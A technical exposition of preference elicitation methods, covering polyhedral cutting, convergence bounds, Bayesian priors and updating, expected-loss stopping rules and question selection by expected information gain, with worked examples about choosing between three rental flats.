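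A rule that looks only one question ahead can also ask more questions than necessary, even when it does not get stuck. In the original three-flat problem, a system that starts by comparing A with C always needs a second question to be sure of the best flat. If it starts with A and B instead, it can stop at once for users with w above 0.6, and one comparison of B with C identifies the best flat for everyone else. A with B is therefore the better first question if the designer requires zero regret, but A with C is better if the user might leave after one answer.

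### How fast the set is sure to shrink

More answers never increase minimax regret, but this does not determine how many answers the system needs. According to Wei, Liu and Xu in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, nobody had a bound on that number for the polyhedral method. They agree that the method works very well in practice, and give two reasons why it lacks a guarantee.

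Nothing controls the angle between successive cuts. The software builds the products first, and they determine the cut, which may not be at right angles to the longest axis and may be nearly parallel to the previous cut. Sonnevend's ellipsoid shows roughly where the set is long, but it does not control the greatest distance from the centre to a point of the set or bound how much shorter the set will be after the next answer.

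Parallel cuts are sometimes appropriate. In one example, the feasible set starts out long and narrow, and the first four cuts of a polyhedral method are nearly parallel. Post-choice symmetry requires such repeated cuts across a long, thin set. A proof has to show that they do not continue after the set has become short in that direction.

Wei, Liu and Xu exclude this by fixing the cuts first and building the questions afterwards. With N attributes whose weights add up to 1, only N − 1 weights are free, so they work in N − 1 dimensions. Each round of their method goes as follows:

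1. Find the minimum enclosing ball, the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. Call its centre c and its radius r.
2. Choose N − 1 boundaries through c, each at right angles to all the others.
3. For each boundary, build two products whose comparison cuts exactly there, and ask the user which is better.

For step 3, suppose the boundary consists of the free weights v with α·v = α·c, where α is perpendicular to the boundary. Let the first product exceed the second by αᵢ − α·c on each attribute i from 1 to N − 1, and by −α·c on the last attribute. Since the weights add up to 1, the difference in utility between the products is α·v − α·c, which is zero on the boundary and changes sign across it, as required.

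After a round of N − 1 answers, the remaining weights all lie in one corner piece of the ball. In two dimensions, the two cuts divide a disc into quarters and the answers pick out one quarter. A quarter of a disc of radius r fits inside a disc of radius 0.707r. In general the corner piece fits inside a ball of radius r√(1 − 1/(N − 1)). The next round starts with a ball no larger than this, so the shrinkage repeats. If the first ball has radius r₀, then after k rounds

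the distance between any two remaining weight vectors ≤ 2r₀ (√(1 − 1/(N − 1)))ᵏ.

The bound shrinks by the same factor in every round, which is a linear rate of convergence. This rate holds for three or more attributes and any choice of perpendicular directions. Minimax regret shrinks towards zero as the set shrinks towards a single point.

The guarantee is new, but it is weak for questionnaires of realistic length. Suppose the system starts with only the constraints that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and its estimate of the free weights must be guaranteed to fall within a distance of 0.1 of the truth. The theorem's upper bound is then 16 questions for three attributes, 80 for five and 450 for ten. This bound grows roughly quadratically with the number of attributes, whereas the lower bound of Zilberstein and colleagues grows only linearly.

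The actual number of questions may be much smaller than the theorem allows, since the proof assumes the worst case at every step. But Wei, Liu and Xu warn that a full round of perpendicular cuts may achieve less per question than the older method, which always cuts the longest axis. A cut in a direction where the set is already narrow achieves little.

The method also works only if the designer can describe whatever products the cuts require. In an illustration with three attributes, the first question compares a product that scores 0, 0.7 and 0.08 with one that scores 0.7, 0 and 0. A landlord with three existing flats to let could not choose their scores to fit such a question. But only the differences between the two products' scores matter, so the designer can add the same amount to both products or rescale the differences to make the products easier to compare.

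Finally, the theorem assumes error-free answers. All the cuts in a round pass through a point of the feasible set, so the set never becomes empty, whatever the user says. After a wrong answer, the set can shrink toward the wrong weights at the rate the theorem guarantees.

### Nonlinear utility of money

The same geometry works for a person's utility of money, even though it is usually curved because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, approximate the curve with straight pieces between chosen amounts, called breakpoints. The unknowns are the increments in utity from each breakpoint to the next. These cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 if the worst amount has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The expected utility of a lottery is a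 weighted sum of the increments, so each choice between a lottery and a sure amount gives a linear inequality that can cut the polyhedron of possible increments. The approximation can turn a correct answer into a wrong cut if the question involves amounts between breakpoints, so they add the amounts from each new question to the breakpoints. Wei, Liu and Xu instead use only existing breakpoints in each question and add new ones between rounds, which lets them prove convergence for any nondecreasing utility function with a limit on its steepness. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, find the amount whose utility is most uncertain and ask a question that halves the range of its possible utilities. They prove convergence for risk-averse people, again with a limit on steepness. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation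 in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend the cuts to cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities, so the system must learn this distortion as well as the values the person attaches to gains and losses.

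## Bayesian uncertainty and recommendation by expected utility

The feasible set contains the weights that are still possible, but it does not distinguish likely weights from unlikely ones. The Bayesian framework makes this distinction with a probability density over the weights. This density is called the prior, p(w), before the user answers any questions and the posterior after some answers.

### Updating on the answers

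Bayes' rule gives the posterior after answers a₁ to aₙ to questions q₁ to qₙ:

p(w | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ p(w) × P(a₁ | q₁, w) × … × P(aₙ | qₙ, w).

The response model gives the probability of each answer. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system must divide by the total over all weights to make the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the answer probabilities assumes that, for given weights, errors on different questions are independent. The system can also update one answer at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) states the rule in this form.

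Suppose that every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and the user prefers flat A to flat C. If answers are error-free, the posterior is zero below 0.5 and uniform above it, so it covers the same interval as the feasible set. If the user errs with probability 0.1, the system multiplies the density by 0.9 above 0.5 and by 0.1 below. If the user then prefers B to A, the system multiplies the density by 0.9 below 0.6 and by 0.1 above. After rescaling, every value of w is still possible, with a 28% chance that w is below 0.5, a 50% chance that it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and a 22% chance that it is above 0.6.

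### Where priors come from

If other people have already faced the same decision, their utilities can serve as a prior. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) used interviews with women considering tests for Down's syndrome during pregnancy. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each outcome. Each of the 51 women in the database had rated 22 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller assumed that the women belonged to a few groups with similar utilities, and fitted a normal distribution to each group. Group membership was unknown, so their algorithm alternated between estimating the women's groups and re-estimating the distributions. They tried one, two and three groups, and three fitted best.

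Besides making recommendations, a system can use such a prior to identify new users with very unusual utilities and ask them a few extra questions in case of a mistake. The prior can also reduce noise by pulling a user's erratic answers towards what is common in the population. In tests on artificial data, estimates that used the prior were closer to the true weights than estimates that only fitted the answers.

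But a database depends on who was interviewed and how. The 51 women all came from one centre in San Francisco, and Chajewska and Koller left out another 19 who had not finished the interview. Each woman had rated the outcomes by two methods, standard gambles and marks on a visual scale. These methods are known to give very different utilities, so the researchers treated the results as two separate databases, from which a designer could get two different priors.

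Marketing researchers often use a multivariate normal prior, a bell curve in several dimensions, with a mean and variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair of weights. The covariances let an answer about one attribute change the estimated weight on another. If tenants who value quiet usually care little about commuting, evidence that a user values quiet also lowers the estimated weight on commuting. Sauré and Vielma use such a prior in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. Their weights need not add up to 1, because they fix the scale by setting γ = 1 in the logistic model. Large weights then reflect careful answering as well as strong preferences.

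Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, learn from earlier users a prior that accounts for the features of both users and items, so that a new user has to answer fewer questions.

Hierarchical Bayes learns about the population and the individual at the same time. It treats the population mean as another unknown with its own prior, and everyone's answers update both that mean and each person's weights. The normal case shows how the two sources of information combine. Let m be the population mean of a weight and τ the standard deviation between people. If one person's own answers suggest a value e with standard error s, the best estimate for that person is

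(τ²e + s²m) / (τ² + s²).

Suppose that tenants' weights on commuting have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that one tenant's first answers suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is 0.64, still close to the population mean. If further answers still suggest 0.4 but reduce the standard error to 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.46.

Designers without records often use a uniform prior, but what counts as uniform depends on how they describe the weights. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, flat B is best with probability 0.2. If the weight vector has length 1 and every direction is equally likely, the probability is 0.25.

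### Why the mean is enough for a recommendation

With linear utility, the expected utility of an option is

E[w·x] = E[w]·x,

because an average of sums is the sum of the averages. The system can therefore recommend as if the user's weights were exactly the posterior mean. In the flats example, the expected utilities are E[w] for A, 0.6 for B and 1 − E[w] for C. A uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, so the expected utilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the system recommends B. After the two answers above, the mean is 0.52 and the recommendation is still B.

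The result also holds more generally, when the outcome of an action is uncertain. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) choose which action to recommend by replacing the utility of each outcome with its mean and solving the decision problem as if those means were the patient's real utilities.

Averaging utility functions makes sense only on a fixed scale. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on expected utility under a distribution over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. Suppose a user's w is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25. If the weights add up to 1, the mean of w is 0.625 and A beats B by 0.625 to 0.6. If the weight vector has length 1 instead, the second possibility has a larger total weight, so it counts for more in the average and B beats A by 0.68 to 0.66. Chajewska and colleagues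 fix the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 for every patient.

The system needs the whole distribution over w, not just the mean, to choose questions and decide when to stop. Suppose it is certain that one user has w = 0.5, and assigns equal probability to w = 0 and w = 1 for another. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the system recommends B to both users. B is certainly the best flat for the first user, so further questions are pointless. For the second user, B is certain to be 0.4 worse than the best flat, and a single comparison of A with C would probably reveal which flat is best.

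### Stopping by expected loss

Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss of the recommended option x falls below a threshold. The expected loss is

EL(x) = E[max over y of u(y; w)] − E[u(x; w)],

where both averages are over the posterior. The first term is the same whatever the system recommends, so the option with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected loss. To estimate the expected loss, the system draws many utility functions from the posterior, finds the best option for each, and averages how much worse the recommended option is.

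With the uniform prior, flat B has an expected loss of 0.16, compared with a maximum regret of 0.4. If the user then says they prefer A to C, the system recommends A, which has an expected loss of 0.01 if the user never errs and 0.06 if the user errs a tenth of the time. Some of the larger figure comes from the chance that w is below 0.4 and the system should have recommended C.

Some methods use a simpler measure, the largest expected loss against any single rival. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) computes this for the recommended option and stops asking questions when it falls below a set percentage of its initial value. For flat B under the uniform prior, the expected loss is 0.08 against A and 0.08 against C, so this measure is 0.08, half the true expected loss. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore stop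 the questions under the simpler measure but not under the true expected loss. The simpler measure can never exceed the true expected loss, and it can be lower because the best rival may change with the user's weights.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their rule on the utilities of the same 51 women, using four-fifths of them to estimate the prior and the rest as test cases. The decision model had 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the age assumed for the woman, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The expected loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the system seldom stopped too early. But the worst loss for any woman was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the tighter one.

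A fixed threshold ignores the cost of asking. Under Boutilier's 2002 model, the system instead stops when further questions are not worth their cost.

### Approximating the posterior

For the flats, a computer can evaluate the posterior at a thousand values of w and add up the results. This becomes impossible with many attributes. A grid with 100 values for each of 12 weights has 10²⁴ points.

The logistic model gives no formula for the posterior that could replace the grid. A normal prior multiplied by a logistic curve is no longer normal, and each further answer multiplies it by another curve. As Sauré and Vielma explain, computing the posterior's mean and covariance then requires integrals over all the weights at once. Other response models cause similar difficulties. An error-free answer cuts a normal distribution off at a boundary, and under a constant error rate the number of separate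 pieces in the posterior can double with each answer.

The probit model, which assumes normal disturbances instead of Gumbel ones, is a little easier. If the difference in utility between x and y has mean m and variance s² under a normal belief, and each option's disturbance has variance σ², then

P(the user picks x) = Φ(m / √(s² + 2σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this formula and another for the mean after one answer. But the posterior is still not normal, and *LILO* (2025) describes it as intractable.

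Sampling replaces the posterior with a list of weight vectors. In the simplest version, each vector, or particle, has a probability, and the system multiplies that probability by the chance that a user with those weights would give the observed answer. For example, five particles at w = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 might each start with probability 0.2. If the user prefers A to C and answers follow the logistic model with γ = 10, the probabilities become about 0, 0.01, 0.20, 0.39 and 0.40. The mean is 0.737, close to the exact value of 0.742. *GUIDE* (2026), an elicitation system built around a language model, keeps such a particle posterior and also updates it on preferences that users state in their own words.

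With many attributes, a random list may contain few weight vectors near the true ones, so the system needs to draw new vectors from the posterior. Bourdache and colleagues add an unobserved number to each answer, equal to the difference in utility plus normal noise. Given these numbers, the posterior would be normal. The algorithm therefore alternates between drawing the numbers, with their signs fixed by the user's answers, and updating the distribution over the weights. Sauré and Vielma used general-purpose sampling software, with four runs of 5,000 steps each, but found it too slow to use between questions.

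Moment matching is faster. After each answer, the system replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and uses it as the prior for the next answer. Sauré and Vielma's version, part of what they call the ellipsoidal method, relies on the fact that an answer depends on the weights only through D = w·(x − y), the difference in utility between the two options. Suppose that D had mean m and variance s² before the answer and has mean m′ after it. The mean of each weight then changes to

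E[wᵢ] + (m′ − m) × Cov(wᵢ, D) / s².

Finding m′ takes a one-dimensional integral for any number of attributes, and the covariances update in a similar way. In simulations, the resulting estimates differed from those of the slow sampling software by a root-mean-square of only 0.01. The match could be worse if users rarely made errors, because the posterior would then have a sharp edge, which a normal distribution approximates poorly.

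Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, wanted a system that never kept the user waiting more than a few seconds. They adapted TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating game players that, like their system, learns hidden quantities from paired contests. They store only a mean and a variance for each weight and treat the weights as independent, which saves time but loses information. For example, if a user prefers A to C, the commuting weight is probably larger than the rent weight, but separate means and variances cannot fully record that relation.

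Finding the question with the highest expected value of information takes most of the computing time, because the belief must be updated for every possible answer to every possible question. With 20 items, this took Guo and Sanner's program about ten seconds, or about one second when they considered only comparisons that included the current best item. The program's response model assumed that users say they are indifferent between nearly equal items and otherwise always answer correctly. The artificial users instead followed a logistic model. Despite this mismatch, the average loss fell as they answered more questions.

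### When the prior is wrong

The usual objection to Bayesian elicitation is that the prior determines the recommendation. Suppose the designer believes most tenants care mainly about commuting, and chooses the density p(w) = 4w³, with mean 0.8. Before asking any questions, the system recommends A, which has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. Minimax regret over the same range of weights, 0 to 1, still recommends B. Relative to the best option, a user with w = 0.1 would lose 0.8 with A and 0.3 with B.

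Bayesians reply that the user's answers will correct the prior. If this user has a 0.1 probability of answering a comparison wrongly but happens to answer three correctly, the recommendation changes as follows.

| Latest answer | Mean of w | Recommended flat | User's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | A | 0.8 |
| Prefers C to A | 0.67 | A | 0.8 |
| Prefers B to A | 0.47 | B | 0.3 |
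| Prefers C to B | 0.36 | C | 0 |

The reply is right in this case, although the correction takes time. With a uniform prior, the system would have recommended C after the first answer.

The reply fails if the prior gives no probability to the user's true weights. A uniform prior from 0.6 to 1 also has a mean of 0.8, but no answer can make a weight below 0.6 possible, because a prior probability of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. The three comparisons would not change this prior, because users with any weight in that range would answer them the same way. The system would therefore treat all three answers as slips and go on recommending A.

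Even with a prior that excludes nothing, the system can stop asking questions before the answers correct that prior. Under the density 4w³, the initial expected loss of A is 0.018. With a threshold of 0.02, the system would recommend A without asking anything, and the user with w = 0.1 would lose 0.8. If it did ask, the first answer would raise the expected loss to 0.089. A surprising answer can raise expected loss, although no answer can raise minimax regret.

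A simple precaution is to allow for a wrong prior. If the designer gives 90% of the probability to the density 4w³ and spreads the other 10% evenly from 0 to 1, the expected loss of A starts at 0.042. The system then asks a question and switches to B as soon as the user prefers C to A.

If the prior does describe the population, ignoring it can greatly increase the average loss. For users whose weights follow the density 4w³, A loses 0.018 on average and B loses 0.218. Fewer than one in 600 of these users have a w below 0.2. Recommending B to everyone would protect those few but raise the average loss by 0.2. Whether to rely on the prior therefore depends on where it came from. Records of similar users can justify recommending A, but a designer's hunch about commuters is a weak reason to expose anyone to a loss of 0.8.

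Hierarchical Bayes offers some protection against a misplaced prior, because other users' answers can reveal the error. Sauré and Vielma tested this with 100 artificial users who had 12 weights each and often made errors. They moved the true population mean away from the assumed one by as much as a typical user differs from the mean. With questions from the ellipsoidal method, ordinary Bayesian estimates predicted 76% of further choices after four questions and 86% after sixteen, while hierarchical estimates from the same answers predicted 79% and 88%. With questions from the polyhedral method, hierarchical estimates raised accuracy from 74% to 79% after four questions and from 81% to 86% after sixteen. When the assumed mean was correct, hierarchical estimates had no such advantage, and with the ellipsoidal method's questions they did slightly worse after four questions, at 69% against 71%.

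## Expected information gain as a rule for choosing questions

A system with a posterior over the user's weights needs a rule for choosing the next question. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, valued an experiment by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove, regardless of how the result is later used. In preference elicitation, the experiment is a question and the uncertainty is about the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, argue that such a measure suits designers who do not know which decisions the learned model will serve or how harmful its mistakes will be.

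### The expected fall in entropy

For a continuous unknown such as w, the entropy is

H(w) = −∫ p(w) log₂ p(w) dw.

If w is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L, this equals log₂ L. It is 0 for the interval from 0 to 1 and −1 for half of that interval. The negative value is harmless, because only differences in entropy matter. The expected information gain of a question q is

gain(q) = H(w) − Σ P(a | q) H(w | q, a), summing over the possible answers a.

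Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely and answers are error-free. If the system compares flat A with flat C, either answer leaves an interval of length 0.5, so the entropy falls from 0 to −1 and the gain is 1 bit. If it compares A with B, the user prefers A with probability 0.4, and that answer leaves an interval of length 0.4 with an entropy of −1.322. Otherwise the interval has length 0.6 and an entropy of −0.737. The expected entropy is −0.971, so the expected gain is 0.971 bits.

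One bit therefore corresponds to halving the range of possible weights. Narrowing w to a hundredth of its original range requires log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so guaranteeing that precision takes at least seven error-free comparisons.

The expected gain is never negative, but a surprising answer can increase the entropy. Suppose the system puts 90% of its probability on w above 0.5, with the probability spread evenly within each side of 0.5, and users err 20% of the time. If the user says they prefer C to A, the probability that w is above 0.5 falls to 69%, and the entropy rises by 0.42 bits. If the answer is correct, the system had been too confident that w was above 0.5.

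An advantage of expected information gain over minimax regret and expected utility is that it does not depend on how the designer scales the weights. Describing the same beliefs by an angle instead of by w changes the entropy before the answer and the expected entropy after it by the same amount, so the gain stays the same. The gain still depends on the prior.

### A form that is easier to compute

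Expected information gain is awkward to compute directly from its definition. To choose among the 499,500 possible comparisons between a thousand options, the system would have to compute 999,000 posteriors, one for each possible answer, before asking anything. It would also need the entropy of each posterior, which is hard to estimate from samples without bias when there are a dozen attributes.

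Bayes' rule gives a way round this. It implies that

p(w | q, a) / p(w) = P(a | q, w) / P(a | q).

The gain is the average of the logarithm of the left-hand ratio, over all weights and answers that the system considers possible. It must therefore equal the average logarithm of the right-hand ratio, which is

gain(q) = H(a | q) − E[H(a | q, w)].

Here H(a | q) is the entropy of the answer given what the system currently knows, and E[H(a | q, w)] is the average entropy the answer would still have if the system knew the weights. The difference between them is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

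As Houlsby and colleagues point out, this form needs only the current posterior, and when the question is a comparison, every entropy in it is a value of the binary entropy h. It also shows that a question has a high gain if the system cannot predict the answer now but could predict it confidently if it knew the weights.

Houlsby and colleagues also show how to exclude unknowns the designer does not care about. For example, the system may be unsure of both w and the user's reliability, γ. Asking whether the user prefers a flat that is better on both criteria would reveal something about γ and almost nothing about w. If the system counted information about both unknowns, it might ask several such questions. To prevent this, it averages over γ before computing the entropy of the answer for each w.

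### The gain under the three response models

If answers are error-free, the weights determine the answer, so E[H(a | q, w)] is zero and the gain of a comparison is h(p), where p is the probability that the user prefers the first option. The best comparison is the one with p closest to 0.5, as the guideline of choice balance recommends. A choice question can yield more than 1 bit. For example, if the user chooses among all three flats, the answer probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the gain is 1.52 bits.

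With a constant error rate β, the probability that the user says they prefer the first option is β + (1 − 2β)p, and the gain of a comparison is

h(β + (1 − 2β)p) − h(β).

Since h(β) is the same for every comparison, the most balanced comparison is still the best. But at an error rate of 20%, even a perfectly balanced comparison yields only 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, so 3.6 such answers provide as much information as one reliable answer. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) gives an intuitive reason. A user who errs 20% of the time behaves like one who answers truthfully 60% of the time and tosses a coin the other 40%. If the system could identify the coin tosses, it would gain 0.6 bits per question on average. It cannot, so it gains less than half of that.

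A balanced question is no longer ideal when one kind of error is more common than the other. For example, if a user always says yes when the true answer is yes, but also says yes half the time when the true answer is no, a question whose true answer is yes with probability 0.6 yields 0.322 bits, while a balanced one yields 0.311.

In the logistic model, errors depend on how close the options are, so E[H(a | q, w)] varies by question. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the gains in bits are as follows.

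| Comparison | Error-free | Constant error rate of 0.2 | Logistic, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1 | 0.278 | 0.763 |
| A with B | 0.971 | 0.268 | 0.516 |

The two comparisons are almost equally good under the first two models, but comparing A with C is clearly better under the logistic model. The utilities of A and C differ by up to 1, depending on the user, while those of A and B differ by at most 0.6, so more users would be unsure between A and B.

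The extreme case is a comparison of two identical flats. Every user picks each flat with probability 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy would still be 1 bit if the system knew the user's weights, so the information gain is 0.

### Two substitutes that fail

Two substitutes for expected information gain ignore why an answer is uncertain. The first leaves out E[H(a | q, w)] to save effort and chooses the question whose answer is most uncertain. The second, a popular rule, maximises the expected volume removed, which in the error-free case is the share of the feasible set that the answer is expected to rule out. For a comparison, this volume equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the predicted probability of the first answer. Both measures peak at p = 0.5.

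Suppose a landlord lists flat B′, which scores 0.62 on short commute and 0.58 on low rent, so it hardly differs from B. Under the logistic model with γ = 10, the rules assign the following values to four possible comparisons.

| Comparison | Entropy of the answer | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.763 |
| A with B | 0.972 | 0.481 | 0.516 |
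| B with B′ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| B with an identical flat | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both substitutes rank the two useless questions as high as the best question, and higher than the comparison of A with B. It would take more than 300 comparisons like B with B′ to gain as much information as one comparison of A with C.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove the general result for robots that learn how a person wants them to move. A question that shows the user several copies of the same movement has the largest possible expected volume removed but the smallest possible information gain. The name "volume removed" is misleading when users can err. The system multiplies the density at each w by the probability of the observed answer, and the volume removed is the total density lost. If the user chooses between two identical movements by coin toss, the answer halves the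 density everywhere, including at the true weights. After rescaling, the posterior is the same as the prior.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier robot studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation software, which failed to find the true maximum and stopped at a local optimum that was often an informative question. Even so, the questions could be hard. With a uniform prior over speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot might ask whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that information gain leads to easier questions, because it subtracts the user's own uncertainty about the answer. However, this depends on the response model. If the designer assumes a constant error rate, information gain does not favour easy questions, because every question is equally hard under that model.

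Choosing the question whose answer has the highest entropy works when noise contributes the same amount of entropy to every answer. Expected information gain subtracts that amount from the entropy of the answer, so leaving it out does not change the ranking of the questions. The rule therefore also works under a constant error rate. Houlsby and colleagues trace it to statistical models in which the noise is equally large whatever the researcher measures.

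The mistake has recurred in systems built on language models. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer is, and they criticise five earlier methods for assuming that the user's preferences fully determine the answer. Their example is a game of guessing a famous person. The question of whether the person is European has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the system knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. The question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a similar answer entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, so the gain is only 0.01. The shortcut also saves no work here, because the same estimates from the language model are used for both parts of the gain.

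An answer can also be unpredictable for reasons other than error. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks users how they want an AI assistant to answer, for instance with how much detail, and summarises each user by a few hidden traits that link the different preferences. Some preferences may vary widely between people but be nearly unrelated to their other preferences. Choosing questions by answer entropy would put these first, while choosing by information gain about the hidden traits favours questions whose answers also help to predict other preferences.

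Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, tested the rules on 1,000 artificial subjects, whose noisy choices between lotteries followed one of four economic theories. Two rules identified the right theory less often than asking random questions. One maximises the entropy of the answer, and the other maximises the probability of the hypotheses an answer would eliminate, which is a form of volume removal. Information gain did better than random questions.

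### Estimating the gain

The usual estimate uses a sample of weight vectors, w₁ to w_M, from the posterior. For each question, the system takes these steps:

1. Compute the probability of each answer for every sampled weight vector.
2. Average these probabilities over the sample, and take the entropy of the result. This estimates H(a | q).
3. Take the entropy of the answer separately for each weight vector, and average those entropies. This estimates E[H(a | q, w)].
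4. Subtract the second number from the first.

In one dimension, even a tiny sample can be enough to estimate information gain. With five equally likely values of w, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and γ = 10, the estimate is 0.746 bits for A with C (the exact value is 0.763) and 0.514 bits for A with B (the exact value is 0.516). But five equally likely weight vectors have an entropy of only log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so no series of questions can appear to yield more than that. With a small sample, the estimated uncertainty therefore runs out long before the system has learned the weights, unless the system draws new vectors as it goes.

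Bıyık and colleagues note that this computation takes about as long as the one for volume removal. It can still be slow, because 499,500 comparisons and a sample of 1,000 weight vectors require about half a billion answer probabilities. Some systems simulate answers at random instead of averaging over all of them, which adds noise. Choudhury and colleagues avoid this noise by offering only multiple-choice answers and summing over all of them.

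If the response model is probit and the posterior is approximately normal, no sampling is necessary. Let m and s² be the mean and variance of the difference in utility between the two options. Houlsby and colleagues measure utility in units such that the random disturbance to this difference has a standard deviation of 1, and derive the approximation

gain ≈ h(Φ(m / √(s² + 1))) − C exp(−m² / (2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

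where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. For a balanced question, with m = 0, this reduces to 1 − C / √(s² + C²). The gain is 0.005 bits if s is 0.1, 0.28 bits if s is 1 and 0.67 bits if s is 3. Among balanced questions, the best is therefore the one for which the system is least sure how large the difference in utility is.

The designer must also specify the amount of noise, which may vary from answer to answer. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, asked people to compare vibrations of a game controller and to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The system assumed that the standard deviation of the noise was 900 times as large for the least confident answers as for the most confident ones. But it had to choose each question before the user rated their confidence, so it computed every gain with one fixed noise level. Assuming the wrong noise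 level can distort the gain. A system that assumed γ = 1,000 would compute an expected gain of 0.88 bits from comparing B with B′, which greatly overrates the question for a user whose γ is 10.

Even with a fast formula, there can be too many possible questions to evaluate them all. If a question can ask people to choose from any two or more of 20 products, there are over a million possible questions. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* sorts the candidate questions by the number of products they show and divides them into blocks. It computes the gain of one question from each block, then draws most of its further candidates from the block whose question had the highest gain and a few from the other blocks. The paper includes a proof that this search is more efficient than random search.

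Pallone and colleagues compare the computation needed to choose questions by information gain with that needed to choose the question that most improves predictions of the user's answer to a random later comparison. The second rule requires evaluating every combination of a question and a later comparison. With 15 options, there are 11,025 combinations, about as many as the comparisons that information gain requires scoring for 149 options.

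### How good is a rule that looks one question ahead?

Information gain is usually a myopic rule that chooses one question at a time, because planning a whole series takes too much computation. The expected gains of successive questions add up to the total expected fall in entropy, but a very informative first question might leave only poor ones to follow.

Pallone and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if two conditions hold. One is that errors depend only on which option is truly best, as in the constant-error model. The expected gain of a question then depends only on how it splits the probability, and its maximum is a fixed number called the channel capacity. For comparisons with a 20% error rate, the capacity is 0.278 bits, so the expected gain from K comparisons is at most K × 0.278 bits, however far ahead a method looks.

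The other condition is that the designer can invent options freely, so the system can always find a balanced comparison, whatever the posterior. In their version the weights may be negative and need not add up to 1, so each comparison cuts the space of weights along a boundary through the origin. Suppose 30% of the probability lies on one side. Rotating the boundary by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the share on that side changes smoothly from 30% to 70% and must be exactly 50% somewhere in between. The myopic rule therefore gains 0.278 bits from every comparison, and no other method can beat it.

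With a fixed list of options, the ideal split may not be available. A small departure from it loses little information, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the ideal. When 20% of answers are wrong, a split of 40 to 60 loses 0.010 bits and a split of 30 to 70 loses 0.042 bits.

With a fixed list of questions, the myopic rule can still choose a poor order. Suppose that w is uniform from 0 to 1, answers are error-free, and the only available questions are whether w is above 0.45, 0.7 or 0.85. The myopic rule starts with 0.45, which yields 0.993 bits. If w is below 0.45, the other two questions add no information, and the expected total from two questions is 1.54 bits. Starting with 0.7 yields only 0.881 bits, but a useful question remains after either answer, and the expected total is 1.84 bits.

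The proof does not cover the logistic model either, because its error rate depends on the weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for any finite list of questions. To gain at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best series of questions, the myopic rule needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, it needs at most 2.3 times as many to gain 90% of the best possible information. Their proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which a question adds less information on average to a large set of earlier questions than to a small one.

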